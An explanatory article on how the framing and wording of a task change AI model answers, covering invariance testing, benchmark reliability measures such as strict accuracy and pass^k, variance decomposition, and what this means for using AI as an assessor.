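# How AI performance depends on the way a task is framed, and what that means for trusting AI as an assessor

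## What a task framing is and why one score can mislead

Task framing is how a person presents a task to an AI system, apart from what they ask. It includes the wording, the format, the order of the options, any role the system is given, the stated stakes, who is asking and in what setting. An AI system can answer a question correctly under one framing and wrongly under another. This matters most when somebody will act on the answer, as a patient or an examination board might.

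One way to ask about two common painkillers is "Can an adult take ibuprofen and paracetamol at the same time?" An examiner might turn this into a multiple-choice item, "Which of these can an adult take together with ibuprofen: (A) naproxen, (B) aspirin or (C) paracetamol?" Someone at home might type, "I'm 34, took ibuprofen for my back and then paracetamol straight after without thinking, have I done something really stupid??"

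The correct answer is the same in all three cases. According to *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, a guidance page from the NHS, Britain's public health service, adults can take the two together if they need to, though it is worth trying each alone first. Naproxen and aspirin are wrong answers because they belong to the same family of drugs as ibuprofen, and taking either with it raises the risk of stomach ulcers. A good reply to the worried message would be kinder than an exam answer and would probably ask how many tablets the person took, but it should reach the same conclusion about the combination.

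A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives a question as part of a single text called the prompt. The prompt often contains more than the user's words. The company that runs the service may put its own instructions first, and a researcher may add a few worked examples. From all this text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Every part of the framing, including the punctuation, enters the calculation because no separate step extracts the question from its wording.

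The software usually picks tokens partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Engineers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but outputs can still vary. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text may then change too. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) describes a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs.

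Researchers usually measure a model's skill with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Each question typically appears in only one wording, and is often run only once, so the score doesn't show how much the model's answers vary with framing or from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that one run in a fixed environment gives no information about whether the system would succeed on the same task tomorrow, or if the instruction were rephrased.

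### Which changes of answer are failures

Framings are equivalent when they call for the same correct answer, as the three painkiller questions do. A system is invariant when it gives the same answer under equivalent framings. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write this requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is the system, x is the question, and T is any change that preserves the question's meaning. A flip is a change of answer or verdict between two equivalent framings, or after a challenge that brings no new evidence, such as "are you sure?" A flip is corrupting if it moves away from the correct answer and corrective if it moves towards it. Invariance is a weaker property than correctness, because a system could be invariant while wrongly telling everyone who asked that ibuprofen and paracetamol are a deadly mixture.

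Some framings are clearly equivalent because the correct answer stays the same, such as when the options are numbered instead of lettered or, in an example from Rabanser and colleagues, when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan". If a model's answer changes between such framings, something has gone wrong.

Other changes should alter the answer. Suppose the person asking about the painkillers is nine years old. For children, the NHS's *Taking paracetamol for children with other medicines and herbal supplements* permits both medicines but only one at a time, unless the child's doctor or nurse gives different instructions. The Irish health service's *Giving your child paracetamol with other medicines* gives the same rule. A system that gave the nine-year-old the adult's answer would be consistent but wrong. If a children's doctor asks, a useful reply would discuss when to make an exception,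 since the doctor can make one.

Companies also build in such differences on purpose. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes principles for ChatGPT to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm and dangerous substances when the user is aged 13 to 17. A model can rightly adapt its advice, detail and tone to the person asking, as long as what it says about the drugs remains true.

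Reasonable people would disagree about whether some changes in framing should change the answer. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how patients' wording affects medical answers. In one of its templates, the patient reports that a doctor expects a treatment to work, then asks for the model's opinion. In another, the doctor expects it to fail. Both versions came with the same summaries of clinical trials, so within the experiment the model's reading of the evidence should not have changed. Outside the experiment this is less clear, because a doctor who has examined the patient knows things that no trial summary contains, and it is sensible to give that opinion some weight. It is hard to tell from a single changed answer whether the model is doing this or agreeing with whichever authority the user cites, which would not be sensible.

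Questions of opinion raise a different difficulty, because they have no agreed correct answer that we can use to judge whether two framings are equivalent. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares belief-style questions with objective ones for roughly this reason, to separate general prompt noise from instability specific to subjective questions. We can still want consistent answers about politics or values, but a changed answer there is not an error in the way that a wrong dose is.

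A model's answers also vary by chance. As a control, Yun and colleagues asked models the same positively worded question twice. Across eight models, the two replies drew the same conclusion from the trials 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative ("How effective is X?" and "How ineffective is X?"), agreement fell to 72.0%. The drop is statistically significant, but most of the disagreement was present even when the wording stayed the same. A study without that control would have attributed all of it to framing.

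### From invariance tests to a 76-point spread

The idea of testing language software this way predates chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed it from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without examining its internal workings. Their method, CheckList, includes invariance tests, which change the input in a way that should not affect the output, and directional tests, which change the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Neither kind needs an answer key, because the tester only compares the system's outputs with each other, so it is easy to run thousands of these tests.

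The testers examined commercial services that rate whether a text is positive or negative. When they swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, the rating changed in 20.8% of cases for Google's service, 14.8% for Amazon's and 7.0% for Microsoft's. When they added negative phrases such as "You are lame" to the tweets, Google's service rated the result as noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time. They also tested two research models that had beaten human accuracy on a benchmark for spotting duplicate questions. Swapping the order of the two questions changed the models' answers in 4.4% and 2.2% of cases.

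Those systems each did one narrow job. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied the same question in general language models, using only about the most trivial changes possible. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats that varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering style but kept the words the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, which is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

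The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. With LLaMA-2-13B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, it reached 76 points, and a wider search over 320 formats found a spread of almost 88 points with a larger model of the same family. In one task, a model had to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Deleting two colons, one after "passage" and one after "answer", raised its accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Blind guessing among four options would get about 25%, well above 4.3%, so something about the colons pushed the model towards wrong answers.

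Sclar and colleagues found that having everyone use one good format would not solve the problem, because a format that suited one model often did not suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points under a different format. They recommended reporting a range of scores across plausible formats.

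Those figures are for models from 2023. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found newer models much steadier and traced a good part of the earlier sensitivity to rigid scoring methods that marked correct answers wrong. The methods they criticize include ranking the permitted answers by probability, which Sclar and colleagues mostly used. *Brittlebench* (2026), however, found that frontier models show a similar kind of sensitivity to smaller ones.

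### Being able to do a task and doing it dependably

Two systems can both score 90% on a test of 100 questions but fail in different ways. One always fails the same ten questions. The other has a one-in-ten chance of failing any question each time it is asked, depending on the wording or on luck. If every question is asked five times, the first system gets 90 right every time, while the second gets only about 59 right all five times (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In a sense the second system is more able, because it can answer every question. But its users can't learn which questions to take elsewhere, as users of the first system can.

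A system has the ability to do a task if it succeeds under some framing, and it is dependable if it succeeds under every framing that should make no difference. An average score can hide this distinction because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a set of hard science questions 100 times each. Opening with "Please" instead of "I order you" changed accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction. The differences evened out over the whole set, so anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that politeness has no effect. When the researchers counted a question as passed only if all 100 answers were right, GPT-4o barely beat guessing under most of the wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that differences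 between paraphrases cancelled out in the same way.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably across AI models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, but overall reliability rose only a little. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carried out tasks in several steps with tools such as web browsers and databases. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again with five paraphrased instructions and with deliberate faults in its tools. The measure of overall reliability combined consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's confidence predicted its success.

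Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but models varied widely in how much rewording the instructions affected them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. The study is decent evidence that dependability improves more slowly than scores. The size of the lag is uncertain because the study used only two benchmarks, one of which was cut to 26 tasks due to errors in the original.

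### When the output is a verdict on somebody

People increasingly use AI models to score or compare work. A model used this way is called an AI judge, or "LLM-as-a-judge". Hua and colleagues used one in place of rigid scoring software, giving it the question, the correct answer and another model's response, and asking whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning. An assessor is any person or system whose verdict decides something that matters to others, such as a diagnosis, a mark or a ruling. By this definition, an AI judge is an assessor when it marks school-leaving examinations, but hardly one when it helps a researcher compare two chatbots.

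A good average is not enough for an assessor. Suppose an AI judge marks 1,000 exam essays, wrongly failing 50 students and wrongly passing 50 others. The pass rate is correct, so the exam board would see no problem in its statistics. But each student gets only one verdict, and the undeserved passes don't help the students who were wrongly failed. If the verdicts depended on page layout, two equally good essays could get different results, and the student who failed would have little basis for an appeal.

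The losses may also not be random, since how people write varies with their schooling, their first language and how frightened they are. This still needs testing. Yun and colleagues checked one version of the concern and found no significant evidence that positive or negative wording swayed the models more when the question was in plain language than in technical terms.

Human examiners are inconsistent too, which is one reason for second marking. How much inconsistency is tolerable depends on what happens before a verdict takes effect. For Rabanser and colleagues, it matters whether a person reviews the output first. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant, but they would not accept it working alone.

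## How dependence on framing is measured

To measure how much a system depends on framing, a researcher asks it the same questions in several framings, repeats each version a few times, marks the answers and compares them. A mistake at any of these steps can make the system look more or less consistent than it is.

### Choosing the framings and checking that they are equivalent

The wordings in a test are a sample of the ways people might ask the question, so the researcher first has to decide which differences in wording should not affect the answer. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' writing, recommends fixing the marking scheme and varying only what is irrelevant to it, such as the role given to the model. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different test, and a few words can add one. *Measuring GEO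 Visibility* (2026) gives the example of "for a small nonprofit" in a request for a recommendation. Paraphrases that are almost identical, however, hide how much the wording matters.

Researchers often have a language model write the variants, because a test may need thousands. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini and threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. They then had to check that the remaining paraphrases still meant the same as the original.

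One way to check whether two texts mean the same thing is a similarity score, which compares the numerical representations that a model gives them. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that this isn't good enough for medicine, because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high score even though they are opposites.

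Alkaeed and colleagues used entailment to check whether reworded medical questions kept their original meaning. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The patient has severe chest pain" entails "the patient has chest pain", but not the other way round, because the pain might be mild. A two-way check would reject a variant that had lost the word "severe", which a one-way check from original to variant would accept. The researchers began with 200 questions and ten candidate variants of each, kept the variants that passed a two-way test, had a language model review them, and then asked a clinician to audit the result.

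Faghih and colleagues also combined two-way entailment with a language model's judgment, but the model was GPT-4.1-mini, which had written the paraphrases it was checking. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs, with 92–98% agreement across the datasets. That agreement is high, but even a small share of bad paraphrases can affect many questions. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has four, about 19% of questions will have at least one bad paraphrase (1 − 0.95⁴). A measure that requires the right answer under every wording could then wrongly count the system as failing on up to a fifth of the test.

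*Brittlebench* uses a different criterion. It accepts a variant if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to work it out is missing. This allows typos and clumsy spacing, which real users often produce. A language model checked samples of every type of change, and three experts checked smaller samples of the riskiest types. Overall, 99.8% of the cases they checked kept all the crucial information.

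Checking that two wordings ask for the same judgement is much easier if the researcher rewords only the instructions and leaves the material alone. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this to test whether AI judges give the same verdict when their instructions are reworded. It needed only twenty instruction templates, few enough to read through. Even so, one template in an earlier version had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge seem inconsistent. The researchers now run an automatic check that both wordings allow the same answers and that no answer means opposite things in the two. They acknowledge that this can't prove the two instructions ask for the same judgement.

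### Scoring the answers

Scoring can go wrong even if the variants are sound. If option (C) is paracetamol, software that accepts only "(C)" will mark "paracetamol" wrong. When one wording leads the model to reply with the letter and another to reply with the word, its score will drop although its answer hasn't changed. The AI judge that Hua and colleagues used in place of such software can mark both replies correct, but it has its own prompt, whose wording can also affect the result. Before trusting the total, it helps to read a sample of the apparent changes of answer by hand.

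Suppose System A answers 100 yes-or-no questions in four wordings. It gets 70 right in all four, 20 right in two of them and 10 right in none. System B gets 80 right in all four and 20 right in none. Let N be the number of questions and F the number of framings, and let Yᵢⱼ be 1 if the system answers question i correctly under framing j and 0 otherwise.

| Metric | Formula | System A | System B |
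|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | (1/NF) Σᵢ Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ | 80% | 80% |
| Best-case accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Yᵢⱼ | 90% | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ Yᵢⱼ | 70% | 80% |
| Reliability gap | best-case − strict | 20 points | 0 |
| Flip rate | share of questions whose answer differs between two framings, averaged over all pairs of framings | 13.3% | 0% |

System A's mean is (70 × 4 + 20 × 2) / 400 = 80%. The 20 unsteady questions count as correct in best-case accuracy and as wrong in strict accuracy. The four wordings of each unsteady question form six pairs, and in four of those pairs one answer is right and the other wrong, so the flip rate is 20% × 4/6, or 13.3%.

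*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives a real example of such a pair in its summary of work by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were less consistent on individual questions in the logic task, but their results varied more between questions in the tables task.

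Researchers often split flips by direction. The corrupting flip rate is the share of correct answers that become wrong under a second framing, and the corrective flip rate is the share of wrong answers that become correct. For System A, averaged over all pairs of wordings, equal numbers of answers flip each way (6.7% of the total). The corrupting rate is only 8.3%, while the corrective rate is 33.3%, because System A has four times as many correct answers as wrong ones. The higher corrective rate therefore doesn't mean that rewording does more good than harm.

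Studies also have to state how many framings they used. Adding another wording can only raise best-case accuracy and lower strict accuracy, if it changes them at all, so a reliability gap from four wordings can't be compared directly with one from twelve.

### Telling framing from chance

A system can have a reliability gap even when framing has no effect on it. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time, whatever the wording. If a researcher tries each of four wordings once, the system will get all four right on 66% of questions (0.9⁴) and at least one right on 99.99%. The difference between these figures is a reliability gap of 34 points.

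People who test AI agents measure this sort of unreliability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a test can pick out the one attempt that runs. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k for jobs where the agent has to get it right every time. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

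pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The researcher then averages over all the tasks. With nine successes in ten attempts, there are 210 ways to choose four attempts, and 126 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 60%. Simply raising the observed 90% to the fourth power would give 66%, which is too high on average: the 90% is itself an estimate, and taking the power inflates overestimates more than it deflates underestimates.

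When k equals n, pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent completed on every attempt. *BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming for business software, measures this over five runs. The measure is the same as strict accuracy, but with repeated runs instead of different framings. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that the attempts must be interchangeable. If an agent cancels a booking on its first attempt, someone has to restore the booking before the second.

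According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on every one of eight attempts. If it had had a 61% chance on each task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times, so it must have completed some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The conversations in τ-bench vary between attempts, so its pass^k score, the share of tasks completed on all k attempts, reflects both framing effects and chance.

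To separate them, a researcher has to repeat the same wording as well as change it. Bellibatlu and colleagues give each judge every item four times, twice in wording A and twice in wording B. They then subtract how often the judge agrees with itself on the same wording from how often it agrees across wordings. For the imaginary 90% system answering yes-or-no questions, agreement would be 82% in both cases (0.9² + 0.1²), so the difference would correctly be zero.

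This subtraction can hide the effect of framing when a judge is very noisy, because agreement is already low when the wording stays the same and can't fall much further when it changes. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong setting had made the judge noisy enough to hide the entire effect they later reported. They now draw no conclusions where agreement on the same wording is below 90%.

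A study of one feature, such as the patient's gender, also needs a baseline for the effect of rewording alone, because any edit that changes the gender also changes the words. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference is about seven questions and isn't statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

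They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, comparing each effect with the effect of paraphrases that changed a similar share of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

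Yang and colleagues also found that flip rates were much worse at detecting effects than measures based on the model's probabilities. If rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes and the flip rate doesn't change. Flip rates are easier to interpret when someone will act on the answer, but a study using them needs many questions to find a small effect.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove dependence on framing. Kishore notes that a low temperature makes repeated runs agree more closely but doesn't reduce differences between wordings. A model that is almost evenly split between "yes" and "no" can therefore give the same answer on every run until a trivial rewording changes it.

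### Splitting the variance and planning a test

With several framings and several runs of each, a researcher can work out how much each source contributes to the variation in the results. For a single system, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) divides into four parts:

Var(Y) = σ²(question) + σ²(framing) + σ²(question × framing) + σ²(run)

The question part is large if some questions are reliably easy and others hard. The framing part is large if one wording raises or lowers scores across questions. The question-by-framing part comes from wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others, as "please" did in the experiments by Meincke and colleagues. The run part is the variation between runs of the same prompt.

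For System A, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The 20 unsteady questions, each right half the time, contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is 31% of the total. If the system gets 80 questions right under every wording, none of this belongs to the framing part. It must be question-by-framing variance or luck, and we can't distinguish the two with only one run per wording.

*Brittlebench* has this limitation. It attributes up to half of the variance in a model's results to typos, paraphrases and other surface changes, but treats that figure as an upper bound because it ran each variant only once. Such a bound can be very loose. If the imaginary 90% system were tested once in each of four wordings, the same calculation would attribute about 75% of the variance to wording, when the true share is zero.

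Generalizability theory uses these components to plan a test. Educational testers have long used it to work out how many human markers and how many tasks they need. A pilot, called a G-study, estimates the components. A second calculation, called a D-study, predicts how precise the result would be with other numbers of questions, framings and runs. For an average score from N questions, F framings and R runs of each, the variance is

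σ²(question)/N + σ²(framing)/F + σ²(question × framing)/(NF) + σ²(run)/(NFR)

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a longer version of this formula that also covers AI judges and temperature. Adding questions doesn't reduce the framing term. If scores differ between wordings with a standard deviation of two points, a test in one wording has that two-point uncertainty whether it has 100 questions or 100,000. The usual margin of error omits this uncertainty and shrinks as the test grows, so a large test in a single wording can look far more exact than it is.

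The framing term is sometimes small. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the average score, while all the terms involving wording together made up 2.7%. It therefore made sense to add questions until they ran out, and then add wordings. Running one wording three times instead produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

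The calculation changes if the aim is to mark individuals, because the marker is then trying to detect differences between pieces of work. Kishore illustrates this with simulated data in which three models rate 120 learners' written requests to a professor for more time. Each model rates every request five times under each of four wordings of the marking instructions. When one model repeats one wording, its ratings appear highly reliable, with an agreement statistic of 0.91 to 0.94 out of 1. But the generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the ratings that reflects differences between the requests, is only 0.74 for a single rating once wordings and models also count as sources of error.

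| Wordings | Models | Runs | Ratings per response | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

In the simulation, repeating a rating five times reduces error less than using four wordings once each. Using two wordings with each of two models also takes four ratings but reduces error further, because the largest source of error is disagreement between models about which responses are better. Repeating or rewording the task with one model can't average that out. The simulation illustrates the method, and its numbers aren't estimates for any real model. Estimates from so few wordings are very imprecise, so Kishore suggests using six to ten.

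Studies seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Two or three runs were enough to estimate the components.

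*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that averaging over repeated runs can help a great deal when two models are compared on the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels out much of the difficulty, and random variation between runs makes up more of what remains. On a programming test with 164 questions, two models that score around 50% would have to differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to tell them apart. Comparing them question by question and averaging over runs reduces this to 2–4 points. A comparison of framings also uses the same questions on both sides, so Wang's result is probably the better guide for it.

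Deciding whether a particular question is sensitive to framing takes even more runs. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of whether models refuse harmful requests, a single run of the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), estimates of a model's behaviour on a question stabilised after about 20 runs.

### Chosen questions and worst wordings

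Testing a rewording only on questions that a model first answered correctly can make the rewording look harmful even when it has no effect. The imaginary 90% system would get 10% of those questions wrong on a second attempt, whatever the wording. Testing only on questions it first got wrong would make the rewording look helpful, because the system would get 90% of them right the second time. In both cases, the researcher has chosen questions partly for good or bad luck that won't carry over to the second attempt.

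Faghih and colleagues calculate flip rates from questions that a model first got right. They turned off random sampling, which removes most of the random variation between runs, but which questions are included still depends on the original wording. If a model can answer a question in only half of its possible wordings, the question is included only when the original is one of those, so the paraphrases can only look worse. They also report how many wrong answers become right after rewording, which helps, although System A shows how misleading the two percentages can be without the underlying counts.

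A better method is to choose questions using one set of runs and measure flips on a fresh set, which should include the original wording again as a baseline. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when a company replaces one model version with another, kept its selection data separate in this way. It looked for benchmarks in which at least 35% of the sampled questions were ones that some model got right only some of the time, and left the screening results out of the main analysis. This deals with luck in the selection, but the chosen benchmarks still contain unusually many borderline questions, so the rates of change found there may not hold for questions in general.

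Reporting only the worst wording exaggerates in a similar way. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whatever the wording. Its score on any one wording will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Over ten wordings, the best and worst scores will typically be about 12 points apart. Chance could easily explain a ten-point spread on a test this small, but not the 76-point spread that Sclar and colleagues found.

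*Brittlebench* groups its changes into families and reports the largest drop within each. A family with more members will tend to have a larger worst drop simply because of its size. Which wording scores best or worst is also unstable. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), the top-ranked prompt frequently changed from one evaluation to another, especially when the budget was small.

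It also helps here to split the data, so that a researcher finds the worst wording on half of the questions and tests that wording on the other half. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used random splits to check a related bias, which comes from choosing the best of three simple guessing rules on the same data used to score them. The bias averaged 0.011 and reached 0.046 on one dataset.

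A worst wording that still lowers scores on fresh questions matters if users can choose their words to get a particular verdict, or if a single error would be serious. For most other purposes, we also need to know how often people write that way. A 20-point drop is a much bigger problem if one user in ten would type the phrasing that causes it than if nobody has ever used that phrasing.

### Questions where the answer should change

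A program that answers "yes" to everything never flips and has no reliability gap. If "yes" is the correct answer to 90% of the questions, its strict accuracy is 90%, well above that of both System A and System B.

In the earlier version of the JudgeSense benchmark, the better candidate came first in every comparison, so a judge that always answered "A" could not be distinguished from a perfect one. The current version still gives a perfect consistency score to a judge that is consistently wrong, because Bellibatlu and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question.

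To keep a program from scoring well by always giving the same answer, a researcher can pair each question with a near-copy that has a different correct answer. For example, "Can an adult take ibuprofen and paracetamol at the same time?" could go with "Can an adult take ibuprofen and naproxen at the same time?", where the answer changes from yes to no. A program that always says yes gets exactly one question right in each pair. If the researcher gives credit only when both answers are right, this program scores 0%, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

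These controls are similar to CheckList's directional tests. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general requirement as equivariance, or f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), where f is the model, x is the question, g is a change to the question, and g′ is the change that should follow in the answer. Invariance is the special case in which g′ leaves the answer unchanged. For training models to be consistent, they recommend combining any reward for consistency with one for correct answers, because a model could otherwise earn the consistency reward with a trivial solution.

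A system can pass all these tests and still respond to the wrong feature of the text it rates. Kishore built a bias towards longer responses into simulated ratings. The usual checks missed it, because the averaged model ratings were highly reliable and correlated at 0.88 with the average of three human raters. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of each response. For every extra nine or ten words, the model ratings rose by about 0.23 points relative to the human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5. Repeating or rewording the instructions could not have revealed this, because every model had the same bias under every wording.

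## The same question in different words

Rewording a question usually moves a model's average score by only a few points, but it changes a much larger share of the individual answers. Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from bad paraphrases or clumsy marking.

### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models the questions from four benchmarks, first as written and then in the paraphrases they had checked to make sure the meaning was unchanged. The benchmarks were SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). Four models were from OpenAI, two from Meta's Llama family and seven from Alibaba's Qwen family. All date from 2025 or earlier, so the study includes none of today's leading models.

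The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the study, and Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest. Each answer received a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". "Changed label" is the share of questions whose label under the original wording differed from the most common label under the paraphrases. "Mixed labels" is the share of questions whose paraphrases did not all get the same label.

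| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, paraphrases | Changed label | Mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SimpleQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
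| Qwen3-0.6B | TruthfulQA | 20.4% | 21.3% | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | MATH-500 | 58.9% | 55.4% | 23.3% | 27.1% |

Across all 13 models, the average score usually moved by less than five points and never by more than 7.3. A small change in the average can hide larger changes in individual results. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 309 of 405 questions correctly in the original wording. Judged by the most common label across the paraphrases, it no longer got 18 of those right, but it did get 13 right that it had originally missed. Its score fell by only five questions, or 1.2 points, although the results for 31 questions had changed.

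The study found that up to 23% of questions (30 of 129) changed label and up to 47% had mixed labels. Both headline figures come from Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

On the two factual benchmarks, answers were labelled correct, wrong or not attempted, so a label could change without a change in correctness. Qwen3-0.6B got nothing right on SimpleQA in the original wording, so almost all of the 9.1% in the table is movement between wrong answers and "I don't know". Qwen3-1.7B scored the same on TruthfulQA before and after rewording, although 89 of its 385 labels changed. It lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, and the remaining 45 changes were between wrong answers and non-answers. Those changes matter to users too, since a confident mistake can do more harm than admitting ignorance.

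Strict accuracy is much lower than the ordinary score. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 85.7% of questions correctly under at least one wording and 58.5% correctly under every wording, a reliability gap of 27 points. The figures for the mathematics benchmarks are less certain because the paper gives two different values for strict accuracy on them (70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K).

Some of the instability on GSM8K probably comes from faulty paraphrases. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs, the lowest rate of the four benchmarks. A stricter check, which kept a paraphrase only if a second model also accepted it, raised agreement to about 98%. With GPT-5 as the second model, the share of changed labels fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. For Qwen3-0.6B it rose slightly, from 17.7% to 18.8%. Faghih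 and colleagues conclude that their findings hold under the stricter check. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, an already small effect shrank by a third to a half.

The benchmark questions may also have been in the models' training data, so that the models learned the answers along with the exact wording. This can't be the whole explanation, because paraphrasing sometimes helps, as it did on the 13 questions that GPT-4.1 gained on TruthfulQA. Memorisation seems more likely on GSM8K, where average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, though a small share of broken paraphrases would produce the same drop.

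### Synonyms, sentence structure and typing errors

A paraphrase can change the words, the grammar or both. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested each kind of change separately on 23 models. One set of paraphrases replaced words with synonyms, and the other kept the words but rearranged the sentence, for example from active to passive.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. The gap between the two was smaller on SQuAD, where the model has to find the answer in a passage (3.4 and 2.7 points), and on AMEGA, where written answers about clinical cases are marked out of 50 (1.25 and 0.54 points). Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on familiar words than on an abstract grasp of language.

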